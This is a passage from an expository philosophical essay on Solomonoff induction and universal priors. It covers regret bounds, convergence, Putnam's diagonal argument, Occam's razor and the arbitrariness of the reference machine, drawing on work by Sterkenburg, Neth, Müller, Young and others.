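3. She multiplies each hypothesis's probability for $x$ by its weight, and sums:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_i w(i)\,\mu_i(x).$$

The result is a Bayesian mixture. After seeing $x$, she assigns probability $\xi(xb)/\xi(x)$ to the next bit being $b$. This equals the average of the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by her posterior credence in each, so she needs no separate rule for updating.

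A hypothesis is computable if some program can calculate its probabilities to any desired accuracy. Programs are finite strings, so in principle the agent could list them from shortest to longest and cross off those that don't define a probability distribution, though crossing them off raises a problem discussed later. The remaining hypotheses include coins with any bias that a program can calculate, weather that depends on the previous three days, and a coin that lands heads on exactly the prime-numbered tosses. Sterkenburg recounts in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* how the philosopher Hilary Putnam used a law about prime-numbered positions to argue against Carnap's inductive logic. Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider such a law, while Putnam thought that existing scientific methods could establish it and that any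 adequate reconstruction of those methods must be able to do the same.

### Dominance and the regret bound

No term in the sum is negative, so the mixture is at least as large as any one of its terms:

$$\xi(x) \ge w(i)\,\mu_i(x) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

The mixture dominates each hypothesis it includes. If a hypothesis has weight $2^{-20}$, about one in a million, the mixture gives every sequence at least about a millionth of the probability that the hypothesis gives it.

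Dominance limits how badly the agent can predict. Suppose that she loses $-\log_2 p$ bits whenever she gave probability $p$ to the bit that actually came. Being certain and right costs nothing, an even split costs 1 bit, and a probability of 1/1024 costs 10. The probabilities of successive bits multiply to give the probability of the whole sequence, so her losses add up to $-\log_2 \xi(x)$. Someone who relied on hypothesis $i$ alone would lose $-\log_2 \mu_i(x)$. The difference is her regret, and dominance gives a bound on it:

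$$\log_2 \frac{\mu_i(x)}{\xi(x)} \;\le\; \log_2 \frac{\mu_i(x)}{w(i)\,\mu_i(x)} \;=\; -\log_2 w(i).$$

A hypothesis with a weight of $2^{-20}$ can therefore outperform her by at most 20 bits in total, however long the sequence is.

For example, suppose she gives weight $2^{-20}$ to the hypothesis that a coin always lands heads and the rest to the hypothesis that it is fair. The coin then lands heads every time.

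| Heads so far | Credence in "always heads" | Probability of heads next | Total loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.5005 | 9.999 |
| 15 | 0.03 | 0.515 | 14.96 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 19.00 |
| 25 | 0.97 | 0.985 | 19.96 |
| 30 | 0.999 | 0.9995 | 19.999 |

Someone certain of "always heads" would have lost nothing, so her regret equals her loss, which approaches 20 bits but never exceeds it.

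The bound holds on every sequence, with no assumption about what produced it. It also limits the number of bad predictions. If a hypothesis of weight $2^{-20}$ predicts every bit correctly and with certainty, she can give the actual next bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 20 times, because each such prediction adds at least one bit to her log loss. The bound does not determine when these predictions occur. A coin that lands heads a billion times and then switches to tails might add almost nothing to her loss until the switch.

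### Convergence to the truth

The regret bound compares the agent with hypotheses that may themselves predict badly. But if some hypothesis $\mu$ on her list generates the data, then with probability 1 her predictions converge to those of $\mu$. Statisticians call this Bayesian consistency.

It follows from a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. The theorem compares two probability distributions, here $\mu$ and $\xi$, and requires that every event with positive probability under $\mu$ also has positive probability under $\xi$. Dominance guarantees this, since the mixture gives each event at least $w$ times its probability under $\mu$, where $w$ is the weight of $\mu$. The conclusion is that, with $\mu$-probability 1,

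$$\sup_A \left|\,\mu(A \mid x_1 \dots x_n) - \xi(A \mid x_1 \dots x_n)\,\right| \to 0 \quad \text{as } n \to \infty.$$

The expression on the left is the largest disagreement about any event $A$, including events in the distant future. "Probability 1" here means probability according to the process that generates the data, so the agent will almost surely reach the truth, rather than merely being confident that she will.

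Solomonoff added a bound on the total error in 1978. Sterkenburg (2016) explains in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* that the agent's total expected extra loss over all predictions, compared with someone who knew the true probabilities, is at most $-\log_2 w$. He calls this rapid convergence, but finds it less surprising because there are only countably many hypotheses, whereas convergence theorems usually allow uncountably many.

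A mixture of every computable hypothesis would be universal in two senses. It would converge to the truth about any computable process, and no computable predictor could ever beat it by more than a fixed number of bits. Convergence is guaranteed in general only if the world is computable, and the statistician Mark Schervish doubted that nature is "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are." The second guarantee requires only that the competing predictors be computable. It resembles Hans Reichenbach's argument that induction may fail but will succeed if any method can.

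### Solomonoff's random programs

Solomonoff arrived at his weights by way of a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Suppose someone feeds such a machine an endless string of coin flips. How probable is it that the output begins with $x$? Coin flips produce any given program of $\ell$ bits with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so

$$Q(x) = \sum_{p} 2^{-|p|},$$

where $|p|$ is the length of program $p$. The sum runs over the programs that make the machine print something beginning with $x$, leaving out any program whose opening part already does so. The machine has to be monotone, which means that it prints its output bit by bit and cannot take anything back.

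If the coin flips were the data, a string of a million zeros would have probability $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. If a 100-bit program makes the machine print zeros forever, the string's probability under $Q$ is at least $2^{-100}$. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives a two-line Python loop as an example of such a program. Longer programs that print the same string also add to its probability, but each adds less. *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* connects this weighting with Epicurus's maxim to keep every explanation consistent with the observations and Occam's maxim to prefer the simpler ones.

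The sum is also a Bayesian mixture. A universal machine can read a code $c_i$ for some other machine and then run that machine on the rest of the input. Coin flips produce the code with probability $2^{-|c_i|}$. If $Q_i(x)$ is the probability that machine $i$, given random input, prints something beginning with $x$, then

$$Q(x) = \sum_i 2^{-|c_i|}\, Q_i(x).$$

A hypothesis with a 20-bit code therefore has a weight of $2^{-20}$, and the most it can cost the agent in regret is 20 bits, the length of its code. (Code lengths differ from one universal machine to another, so there are infinitely many Solomonoff priors.)

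Solomonoff's prior is meant to be neutral about the input program, and he applied the principle of indifference to programs of the same length. An agent who is indifferent over programs can learn, unlike the agent who was indifferent over sequences of coin tosses, because many programs print the same simple pattern and few print any given irregular one.

$Q$ is not quite a probability distribution. Some programs print a few bits and then run forever without printing another. If one of them prints 01 and no more, it contributes to $Q(01)$ but to neither $Q(010)$ nor $Q(011)$. So $Q(x0) + Q(x1)$ can be less than $Q(x)$, which makes $Q$ a semimeasure. Neth points out that credences like these are open to a Dutch book. One remedy is to rescale $Q$ at each step, and another is to treat the missing probability as the probability that the data end there.

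We also cannot calculate $Q(x)$ in general, because the sum covers every program that will ever print $x$, and no procedure can determine, for every program that has printed nothing so far, whether it eventually will. We can approximate $Q(x)$ from below by running all programs in parallel and adding $2^{-\ell}$ whenever a program of $\ell$ bits prints $x$. The running total never falls, and it approaches $Q(x)$, but nobody can tell how far below $Q(x)$ it still is. A five-bit program that has printed nothing might print $x$ after a trillion steps and add another 1/32. Functions that a program can approximate from below like this are called semicomputable.

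### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam published a general argument against any such "universal learning machine" in 1963. He required an inductive method to eventually detect any computable pattern, since he thought that scientists could, and to be computable itself, since otherwise it would hardly count as a method. He proved that no method that bases its predictions only on past data can meet both requirements.

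Take any computable predictor, and construct a sequence to defeat it.

1. Calculate the predictor's probability that the first bit is 1. If this is below 1/2, make the first bit 1. Otherwise make it 0.
2. Show the predictor that bit, calculate its probability that the next bit is 1, and choose the next bit by the same rule.
3. Continue forever.

The sequence is computable, because a program that contains the predictor can generate it. The predictor never gives the actual next bit a probability above 1/2, so its log loss is at least one bit at every step. The hypothesis that matches the sequence exactly has zero loss, so the predictor's regret grows without limit.

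Laplace's rule of succession makes a good victim. It starts at 1/2, so the first bit is 0. Its probability for 1 is then 1/3, so the second bit is 1. That brings it back to 1/2, so the third is 0, and so on. The sequence is 010101…, and a child could continue it. Laplace's rule takes account only of how many heads there have been and not of their order, so its predictions get ever closer to 1/2. (For the agent who treats all sequences as equally probable, the same construction gives nothing but zeros.)

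The regret bound guarantees that a mixture over all computable hypotheses would succeed on every computable sequence. Putnam's argument therefore implies that the mixture is not computable, even though every hypothesis in it is. The crossing off is the step that can't be computed, because no program can list exactly the computable distributions. The agent can use a shorter list that a program can produce, but Putnam's construction will then give her a sequence that her mixture fails to learn. If she adds that sequence to the list, the same construction gives another sequence that the new mixture fails to learn.

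Putnam thought a scientist would do better by always accepting the first proposed hypothesis that is consistent with the data. This method will settle on the true hypothesis if it is computable and someone proposes it. But as Sterkenburg points out, following Kevin Kelly and others, a stream of proposals that included every computable hypothesis would be uncomputable. A Bayesian could use the same stream to draw up her list of hypotheses. Putnam's result is therefore a limit on inductive methods in general, not just on those that use priors.

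### Why semicomputable priors do not escape the argument

Levin's version of the theory can seem to avoid the problem, because a similar change works in the theory of computation. No program can list all the computable functions that give an answer for every whole number. If one could list them as $f_1, f_2, f_3, \ldots$, the function $g(n) = f_n(n) + 1$ would also be computable and give an answer for every whole number, but it would differ from every function on the list. If functions that run forever on some inputs are also allowed, the contradiction disappears, because $g(n)$ has no value when $f_n(n)$ has none. A program can list all the functions of this wider kind.

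Levin widened the class of hypotheses from computable probability distributions to semicomputable semimeasures. A program can list all of these semimeasures, and a mixture of them all with computable weights is also a semicomputable semimeasure. The Solomonoff priors are exactly these mixtures. They belong to the wider class and dominate every hypothesis in it. No computable distribution can do this for the class of computable distributions. If an inductive method only had to be semicomputable, the Solomonoff priors would appear to meet both of Putnam's requirements.

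The agent predicts with the ratio $Q(x1)/Q(x)$ rather than with $Q$ itself. She can approximate the numerator and the denominator from below, but raising her estimate of the denominator can lower her estimate of the ratio. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter first proved that these predictions are not even semicomputable, and Sterkenburg gives a simpler proof.

If the predictions were semicomputable, a program could confirm in finite time that a prediction exceeds 1/2 whenever it does. The program could then start a sequence with 1s, search for a point at which the probability of another 1 exceeds 1/2, and put a 0 there. Such a point must exist because "all 1s" is a computable sequence and the predictions converge on it. After the 0, the program could continue with 1s, search for another such point, which must also exist, and put another 0 there. Repeating this forever gives a computable sequence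 in which every 0 comes just when the predictor favoured a 1. The predictions therefore fail to converge on a computable sequence, which contradicts the convergence theorem.

The predictions are only limit computable, a weaker property. This means a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right value, but a later guess may be worse than an earlier one. Widening the class again to all limit-computable predictors doesn't help, because Putnam's original construction also works there if it can use a hypothetical device that solves the halting problem. Sterkenburg finds the same obstacle at every higher level of the standard hierarchy of uncomputability.

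In practice, anyone using the predictor also has to stop approximating at some point and give a number. If she follows a computable rule for when to stop, she is using a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If she doesn't, her method is no more usable than the prior it was meant to approximate. Sterkenburg rejects the defense that the Solomonoff priors are the best available compromise between Putnam's requirements. He argues that they fail both, and that if these really are requirements, we should conclude that no universal method exists.

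### Does the prior justify Occam's razor?

Many writers have taken Solomonoff's theory to show that simpler hypotheses are more likely to lead to the truth. Sterkenburg reconstructs the argument from the same textbook, by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi. Solomonoff's predictors give higher probability to continuations that make the whole sequence more compressible, which is a simplicity bias. They also converge to the truth in essentially every case. So, the argument goes, predictors with a simplicity bias are reliable.

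The argument's weak point is the phrase "in essentially every case", which here means whenever a semicomputable hypothesis generates the data. The Solomonoff priors are the mixtures over exactly those hypotheses, so the argument shows only that a predictor which assumes a semicomputable source is reliable if the source is semicomputable. As Sterkenburg writes, "We got out what we put in, after all." Every Bayesian mixture is reliable in this sense when one of its own hypotheses generates the data.

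The link between short programs and high probability depends on how one describes the prior. In *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability*, Sterkenburg (2017) replaced the fair coin that supplies the machine's input. If the new coin gives 1 nine times in ten, the three-bit input 111 has probability 0.729 and the one-bit input 0 has probability 0.1, so shorter inputs are no longer always more probable. Yet across all universal machines, the biased coin yields exactly the same class of priors as the fair one, as does any computable source of random bits that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability. This result also weakens Solomonoff's appeal to indifference, which relied on inputs of equal length being equally probable.

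The regret bound leads to the same conclusion. Suppose the agent swaps two weights, so that "always heads" gets $2^{-20}$ and some complicated rule gets 1/2. The mixture still dominates every hypothesis on the list and still converges to whichever is true. Only the regret bound changes, to 20 bits if the coin always lands heads and one bit if the complicated rule is true.

A defender can reply that any prior over an infinite list of programs must favor simplicity to some extent. At most 1,024 hypotheses can have a weight of $2^{-10}$ or more, so every program beyond a certain length must have less. But this does not constrain how the agent ranks the first trillion programs. Sterkenburg seems right that dominance accounts for the guarantee and that simplicity adds nothing to it. A preference for short programs may still save an agent many bits if the truth has a short program in her language,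 but the theorems give her no reason to expect that it does.

### The prior as an ideal

Solomonoff accepted that nobody could compute his prior, but suggested in 1997 that it could serve as "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems," like other ideals of rationality that no real reasoner can meet. One can approximate it by limiting how long each program may run, and the approximation approaches the original as the limit rises. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* makes a stronger claim, presenting the theory as an "essentially unique" solution to the problem of choosing a prior for prediction.

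Sterkenburg objects that the standard is too easy to meet. For any computable predictor, one can design a universal machine and choose limits so that the predictor counts as an approximation to that machine's prior. Laplace's rule qualifies, although it never learns to continue the sequence 010101…. The advice to approximate a Solomonoff prior also doesn't specify which one to approximate, or which approximations will do well in the short run. And every computable approximation loses the universal reliability that made the ideal attractive. Sterkenburg thinks little remains beyond advice to include as many hypotheses as possible.

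Sterkenburg applies this to recent work on neural networks. Chris Mingard and colleagues (2025) sampled a network's parameters at random and found that it was far more likely to compute simple functions than complex ones, using a measure of simplicity based on a common file-compression algorithm. They saw a similarity to Solomonoff's theory. Sterkenburg thinks the finding may be an important discovery about one particular inductive bias, but he sees no use in treating that bias as a stand-in for a universal one.

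Neth argues that approximation also undermines a popular reply to the complaint that the choice of universal machine is arbitrary. The reply is that any two Solomonoff priors, suitably rescaled, almost surely come to agree as data accumulate, because they dominate each other. Computable approximations need not come to agree, because each gives probability zero to its own diagonal sequence, while another may give that sequence positive probability. Suppose one agent treats all sequences as equally probable, while another gives half her credence to "always tails" and half to a fair coin. If tails keep coming, the same evidence pushes them towards total disagreement, because the second becomes nearly certain that tails will continue forever while the first still gives that probability zero.

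Neth grants that the conflict would disappear if the agent's real prior were the uncomputable one and she used the approximations only to work out what it implies. But Neth doubts that a physical agent, human or artificial, can have an uncomputable prior, since whatever it represents and acts on seems bound to be computable. If physical agents can have only computable priors, each of their priors gives probability zero to some sequence that a program could print.

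## The choice of programming language behind a universal prior

An agent who adopts a Solomonoff prior has to choose a universal Turing machine, called the reference machine, on which to measure the length of programs. This amounts to choosing a programming language. Her prior treats all input programs of the same length alike, but a hypothesis with a short program in one language may need a long one in another. Defenders of universal priors often reply that the choice hardly matters, and a theorem supports them.

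### The invariance theorem

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ on a machine $U$, written $K_U(x)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes $U$ print $x$. According to the invariance theorem, for any two universal machines $U$ and $V$ there is a constant $c$ such that, for every string $x$,

$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c.$$

The proof relies on the definition of a universal machine, which *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025) quotes from Solomonoff (1964). If $U$ is universal, then for any machine $V$ there is a string $t$ such that $U(tp) = V(p)$ for every program $p$. Solomonoff called $t$ the "translation instructions", and a programmer would call it an interpreter for $V$'s language written in $U$'s.

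1. Let $p$ be the shortest program that makes $V$ print $x$. Its length is $K_V(x)$.
2. Put $t$ in front of $p$. The result makes $U$ print $x$, so $K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + |t|$.
3. $V$ is universal too, so some string $t'$ translates in the other direction, and $K_V(x) \le K_U(x) + |t'|$.
4. Let $c$ be the larger of $|t|$ and $|t'|$. Neither depends on $x$, so the same $c$ works for every string.

A similar argument covers the priors themselves, as Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, shows. A string of coin flips begins with $t$ with probability $2^{-|t|}$, and $U$ then treats the remaining flips exactly as $V$ would. Therefore

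$$Q_U(x) \ge 2^{-|t|}\, Q_V(x).$$

An agent who uses $U$ loses at most $|t|$ bits in total compared with one who uses $V$, however much data they see.

Suppose translating a program from either machine's language to the other's adds $c = 20$ bits. Since $2^{20}$ is 1,048,576, a sequence can be up to about a million times as probable under one machine as under the other. The weights of individual hypotheses can differ by the same factor. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives a looser bound of $4^c$, or about a trillion, if the agents rescale their weights to add up to 1, because the total used for rescaling can also differ between the machines by a factor of $2^c$.

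### What a short program can hide

The theorem allows $c$ to be large. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, imagines tossing a fair coin a million times and calling the result $s$. On an ordinary machine, $s$ almost certainly has no short program, so its probability is about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. A second machine prints $s$ when its program is the single bit 0. If the program starts with 1, it runs the ordinary machine on the remaining bits. The second machine is also universal, because it can run any of the ordinary machine's programs with one extra bit, but it gives $s$ a probability of more than 1/2. The theorem still holds, but $c$ is about a million bits, because the ordinary machine needs a copy of $s$ to emulate the second one.

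The same trick can change a prediction. Suppose an agent's machine $U$ gives ten heads in a row a probability of 0.1 and, after those ten, gives another head a probability of 0.95. Let $V$ be a machine that prints ten heads followed by endless tails if its input starts with 0, and otherwise runs $U$ on the rest of the input. Then $V$ gives ten heads a probability of $0.5 + 0.1/2 = 0.55$, and ten heads followed by a tail a probability of $0.5 + 0.005/2 = 0.5025$. After ten heads, an agent using $V$ therefore expects tails with probability $0.5025/0.55 \approx 0.91$.

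| | Machine $U$ | Machine $V$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ten heads in a row | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Tails next, after ten heads | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| Total loss in bits, if the eleventh toss is also heads | 3.40 | 4.40 |

The agent who uses $V$ loses exactly one bit more than the agent who uses $U$, which is the most the theorem allows, since $V$ needs only one extra bit to emulate $U$. Her confident prediction about the eleventh toss was wrong, but she had predicted the first ten better than the other agent. After the eleventh head refutes her special program, the two agents make the same predictions. But for any finite run of heads, even a million, there is a universal machine that gives more than 90% to tails next.

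The two results are compatible because the constant depends on which two machines are compared. Once those machines are fixed, a single constant bounds the difference between them on every sequence. But no constant works for all machines, so for any given sequence, the choice of machine can make the answer almost anything. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) concedes that for any short sequence and any finite continuation of it, some machine predicts that continuation. It treats this as a problem only for short sequences, and recommends putting the agent's background knowledge, in the extreme case all of scientific knowledge, in front of the new data so that the whole sequence is long.

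This advice is sensible for someone who already has a reference machine and no reason to suspect it. It does not help her choose an ur-prior, because at that stage she has no background knowledge to put in front of the sequence. There is also no length at which a sequence stops being short for every machine, because a designer can build a continuation of the scientific record into a machine just as easily as a continuation of ten heads.

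*Realism about the external world* (2026) describes a more modest approach, which counts only the claims that hold for every universal machine as predictions of the theory. Most theorems about Kolmogorov complexity already have this form. The approach removes the arbitrariness, but an agent who followed it could predict very little about the next toss. After ten heads, one universal machine gives tails a probability of 5% and another gives it 91%, so neither figure would count as a prediction.

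### Agreeing on a machine

Machines with a million random bits built in look contrived, so one natural response is to allow only reasonable machines. Andrei Kolmogorov, who introduced the complexity measure in 1965, doubted that anyone could single out one machine non-arbitrarily. But he thought the complexities assigned by reasonable machines would differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, so the complexity of a text as long as *War and Peace* would be well defined for practical purposes.

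Levin wanted the differences to be smaller. He pointed out that complexity often appears in an exponent, as it does in a universal prior, and that disagreements are then acceptable only if they are limited to some tens of bits. In the 1970s he proposed a specific machine. Gregory Chaitin later proposed one based on the programming language LISP, and John Tromp designed one based on combinatory logic, a minimal language, in which the universal program takes only 425 bits. Choosing a specific machine lets theorists put numbers on constants they usually leave unspecified. Tromp proved, for instance, that describing two strings together takes at most 1,876 bits more than describing the first and then the second with the help of the first's shortest program.

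As far as Bauwens and colleagues can tell, nobody else has made any real use of Levin's machine or Chaitin's. They also think Kolmogorov was too optimistic about how small the constants between ordinary languages are. An interpreter for a language like Pascal could fit into several kilobytes on 8-bit computers, which suggests to them that these constants are roughly 10,000 to 100,000 bits.

The coin from earlier illustrates how much evidence such numbers represent. If a coin really lands heads 80% of the time, each toss favours that hypothesis over a fair coin by 0.28 bits on average. The table shows how many tosses make up for a given difference in prior odds.

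| Difference in bits | Factor in the prior odds | Average number of tosses to make it up |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about a million | 72 |
| 300 | about $10^{90}$ | 1,080 |
| 10,000 | about $10^{3010}$ | 36,000 |

(These are only illustrations. In most languages a fair coin and an 80% coin both have short programs, so the actual difference between them would be far smaller than the cost of a whole interpreter.)

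If people can't agree on one machine, replacing Kolmogorov's definition of a good machine with Solomonoff's stricter one doesn't narrow the choice of complexity measures. Kolmogorov required only that a machine be optimal, which means that its shortest programs are never longer than another machine's by more than a constant. Solomonoff required a universal machine, which can run any other machine's programs once a fixed string is put in front of them. A machine that accepts only programs of even length can be optimal but not universal, because adding the fixed string would sometimes give an odd length. Bauwens and colleagues prove that for every optimal machine there is a universal one that gives every string exactly the same complexity. In outline, programs that begin with enough zeros are never the shortest for any string, so they can be used to emulate other machines without changing any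 string's complexity.

For priors, the stricter definition does exclude some machines. Young describes one that always begins by printing a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. Its prior can dominate every semicomputable hypothesis, but the machine cannot emulate one that never prints anything, so it isn't universal in Solomonoff's sense. Solomonoff's definition still allows contrived machines, such as the one with $s$ built in, which can emulate every machine by way of the ordinary one.

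Another proposal is to demand short translations in both directions between an acceptable machine and some reference machine. This would rule out the machine with $s$ built in, which the ordinary machine can emulate only with a million bits of help. But as *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) points out, it only moves the choice to the reference machine. (That paper is mainly about agents that act as well as predict, for which a bad machine can do more lasting damage.)

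*Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) proposes using the universe itself as the reference machine. The complexity of a message would then be the volume of the smallest physical device that can compute it. Someone who knew enough physics could perhaps work out that volume, but an agent who has seen no evidence doesn't know what devices the laws of physics allow. The paper also reports that Solomonoff once found an objective universal machine and rejected it because it contained no prior information. By then he thought subjectivity was a desirable and necessary part of the theory.

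### Machines that emulate one another

Müller tried to derive a preference among machines from the machines themselves. The machine with $s$ built in needs only one bit to emulate the ordinary machine, but the ordinary machine needs a million bits to emulate it. If unnatural machines are generally hard to emulate, a process in which machines emulate one another at random should spend little time on unnatural ones.

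He turned this into a random walk. Start with any universal machine and feed it one random bit. What the machine then does with the rest of its input defines another machine, and the walk moves there. If only one of the two possible bits leads to a universal machine, the walk takes that one. Müller looked for a stationary distribution, a set of probabilities for the machines that stays the same when the walk takes another step. The probability $\mu(U)$ of each machine would have to satisfy

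$$\mu(U) = \sum_V \mu(V)\,P_V(U),$$

where $P_V(U)$ is the probability that the walk goes from $V$ to $U$. He could then have averaged the universal priors using these probabilities, and no one would have had to choose a machine.

No stationary distribution exists. Müller constructed a series of universal machines $M_1, M_2, M_3, \ldots$ in which $M_1$ emulates $M_2$ with probability 1/2, $M_2$ emulates $M_3$ with probability 3/4, the next probability is 7/8, and so on. Otherwise, each machine returns to a fixed reference machine. He compared them to a computer virus because each mostly emulates slightly modified copies of itself. A walk that reaches $M_1$ has about a 29% chance of never leaving the series, which is the product of these probabilities. Since the walk can reach $M_1$ from any universal machine, it eventually stops returning to the reference machine.

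Müller's walk penalises machines that are hard to emulate but not machines that are bad at emulating others, and some natural changes to its probabilities do defeat the virus. But mathematicians later proved that there is still no stationary distribution if every move the original walk allows keeps a positive probability and the probabilities do not depend on how anyone labels the machines' outputs. Under these conditions, the walk is not even certain to return to its starting point. Sending the walk back to a favourite machine half the time does force a stationary distribution, but this amounts to choosing a reference machine.

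Müller's second proof shows why relabelling matters so much. If the outputs of every machine are relabelled in the same computable way, for example by swapping $s$ with the string 0, the machines still emulate one another exactly as before. A machine and its relabelled version must therefore have the same probability. Every machine has infinitely many relabelled versions, and they cannot all have the same positive probability because the total would be infinite. Every machine must therefore have probability zero.

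The relations of emulation between machines give no reason to prefer one way of encoding the world in strings over another, just as the cube factory problem gave no reason to describe cubes by side rather than by volume. Müller found that some restricted sets of machines do have stationary distributions, but renaming the outputs of all the machines in such a set gives another set that works equally well. He concluded that any attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will face the same ambiguity.

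That conclusion is stronger than his theorem, and someone could resist it by denying that all renamings are on a par. Swapping heads and tails is trivial, while a renaming that swaps $s$ with 0 takes a million random bits to define. Penalising the second for its complexity might seem fair, but measuring that complexity requires a reference machine.

### Averaging over all machines

An undecided agent could also spread her credence over all universal machines. Young calls a distribution of this kind a hyperprior, meaning a prior over priors, and uses it to define hierarchical Solomonoff induction. If the hyperprior gives machine $U_i$ the weight $h(i)$, the agent's probability for $x$ is

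$$P(x) = \sum_i h(i)\, Q_{U_i}(x).$$

Young proves that this average is always itself a Solomonoff prior, and that every Solomonoff prior is an average of this kind.

The first half is fairly easy to see. Each $Q_{U_i}$ is a mixture that gives weight $w_i(j)$ to each hypothesis $j$, so the average gives $j$ a weight of $\sum_i h(i)\,w_i(j)$. These weights are positive and add up to at most 1. For instance, if a hypothesis has weight $2^{-10}$ on one machine and $2^{-30}$ on another, an even split gives it about $2^{-11}$. Some single universal machine gives all the hypotheses these same weights.

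For the other half, take any Solomonoff prior $Q$, and any average $A$ that gives positive weight to every universal machine. $A$ is semicomputable, so it is one of the hypotheses that $Q$ already includes. Remove a small part $\delta$ of its weight, and rescale what is left to get a new mixture $Q'$. Then

$$Q = (1 - \delta)\,Q' + \delta A.$$

$Q'$ still gives positive weight to every hypothesis, so it is also a Solomonoff prior. The equation thus expresses $Q$ as an average over all universal machines, with nearly all the weight on one of them.

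Even the prior of the contrived machine $V$, which predicts tails after ten heads, is an average over all universal machines. An agent who says only that she averaged over every machine has therefore not excluded any Solomonoff prior. She still has to choose the weights, and Young acknowledges that the results depend on this hyperprior just as ordinary Solomonoff induction depends on the machine. He also infers that a useful class of natural machines could not allow arbitrary weights, since these would bring back the whole class of Solomonoff priors.

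A hyperprior does help if the agent sees many separate sequences from the same source. After each one, she can shift weight towards the machines that predicted it well and start the next sequence with the new weights. Her total excess loss over the machine that best represents the source is at most $-\log_2 h$ bits, where $h$ is that machine's initial weight. If $h$ is $2^{-100}$, she loses at most 100 bits more over the whole collection, or an average of 0.1 bits per sequence if there are a thousand. Experience can correct a poor choice of machine here, but how long that takes depends on her initial weights.

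### Neth's dilemma

Many defenders of universal priors accept that the choice of programming language is arbitrary but argue that it will stop mattering, because any two Solomonoff priors, suitably rescaled, almost surely come to agree as data accumulate. Sterkenburg notes that for every pair of Solomonoff predictors, there are still sequences on which their predictions never converge.

Neth objected that computable approximations lose this guarantee because they can rule out different sequences. In 2018, Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved a general theorem that covers the two agents whom a run of tails drove towards total disagreement. If one agent gives positive probability to an event that another has ruled out, she must also give positive probability to the two of them polarising, meaning that shared evidence drives the largest gap between their probabilities for any event towards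 1, the maximum.

The defender can therefore either keep the guarantee of convergence and accept a prior that nobody can use, or use a computable approximation and lose the guarantee. With an approximation, the choice of machine may matter forever. Agreeing on a natural machine would not be enough to prevent this, because two ways of approximating the same machine's prior can also rule out different sequences.

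We could restore convergence by accepting only approximations that agree about which events have probability zero. But each approximation rules out at least one computable sequence, so they would all have to rule out the same ones. This assumes something about the world beyond its being computable, and universal priors were supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary. That is a serious problem for anyone who offers the prior as neutral between all computable hypotheses, though not for a subjective Bayesian, who never expected to do without such assumptions. Even the uncomputable priors are guaranteed to agree only in the limit, which gives no reason to prefer $U$ to $V$ after ten heads.

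### Putting the agent's knowledge into the machine

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, ask how accessible a hypothesis is to a particular agent, given everything she already has, instead of searching for a machine that is right for everyone. Someone who wants to specify the text of *Hamlet* can write it out in full. With the right software she can send a much shorter compressed file, and with an internet connection she can send a shorter command that downloads the text. Three words are enough for a reader who knows the play. The length of the shortest specification depends on what the recipient already has, which the paper calls her information vantage point.

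Formally, the agent has a reference machine $U$ with an extra tape, called an oracle, that holds her information $q$. Programs can look things up on this tape. Her prior is

$$M^q(x) = \text{the probability that } U \text{, given } q \text{ and random input, prints something beginning with } x.$$

This is Solomonoff's prior with different background information. If $q$ is finite, the agent could build it into a new universal machine and use that machine's ordinary prior. The machine with the million-bit string $s$ built in, which seemed perverse earlier, is therefore suitable for someone who has a copy of $s$, but only for them.

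The paper's main theorem compares the agent with a rival who predicts using a program $p$. Up to a constant that depends only on $U$, the agent's regret is at most

$$\log_2 \frac{M^{p,q}(x)}{M^q(x)},$$

where $M^{p,q}$ is the prior she would have if $p$ were also on her oracle tape. This is the number of bits that access to $p$ would have saved her in predicting $x$. A rival can therefore beat her by a wide margin only by having information about the data that she lacks, such as a file of next year's sports results. A second theorem establishes that no short program, even one with a source of random bits, can be expected to produce much information of this kind from what she already has. She couldn't have written a much better predictor herself.

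This justification differs from the claim that simple hypotheses tend to be true. Ebtekar and colleagues argue only that no realistic alternative would do much better, and they say the agent cannot be sure of predicting accurately. The paper acknowledges that the argument applies when predictions are scored by log loss, but not when they are scored by counting right and wrong guesses. A version of Putnam's construction gives a sequence on which the agent guesses every bit wrong, although at least one of the rules "always 0" and "always 1" would have been right at least half the time.

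The choice of reference machine $U$ still matters, since the theorems hold only up to constants that depend on it. The authors suggest that people with different information could agree on a minimal machine as a Schelling point, an option that people settle on because each expects the others to. Everyone could then keep interpreters for their favourite languages on their own oracle tapes. Someone undecided between three languages could store all three interpreters, and using any of them would require only a short pointer and a fixed overhead. The choice of $U$ would then matter much less in practice, at least for people who already share a good deal, but $U$ alone would still determine the prior of an agent with an empty tape.

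An agent with a full tape must also decide which of her past observations belong to the sequence she is now predicting. Putting observations on the tape makes them easy to refer to, but it is different from conditionalizing on them. Suppose she has seen a long run of zeros. If she treats the run as the beginning of the sequence, her probability that the next bit is 1 falls towards zero as the run gets longer. If she instead puts the run on the oracle tape and starts afresh, that probability never falls below a certain positive level, however long the run, because a program that prints 1 first is still short and nothing has yet counted against it.

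## What an agent must already know about itself in order to learn

An agent who decides which past observations to store on an oracle tape can already tell which observations are hers. The three agents with the coin likewise trusted their eyes and memories before the first toss. If the following argument works, no agent can replace all such assumptions with evidence about herself, so every agent starts with some privileged information about herself.

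1. To update on an input, an agent needs the probability of receiving that input under each of her hypotheses.
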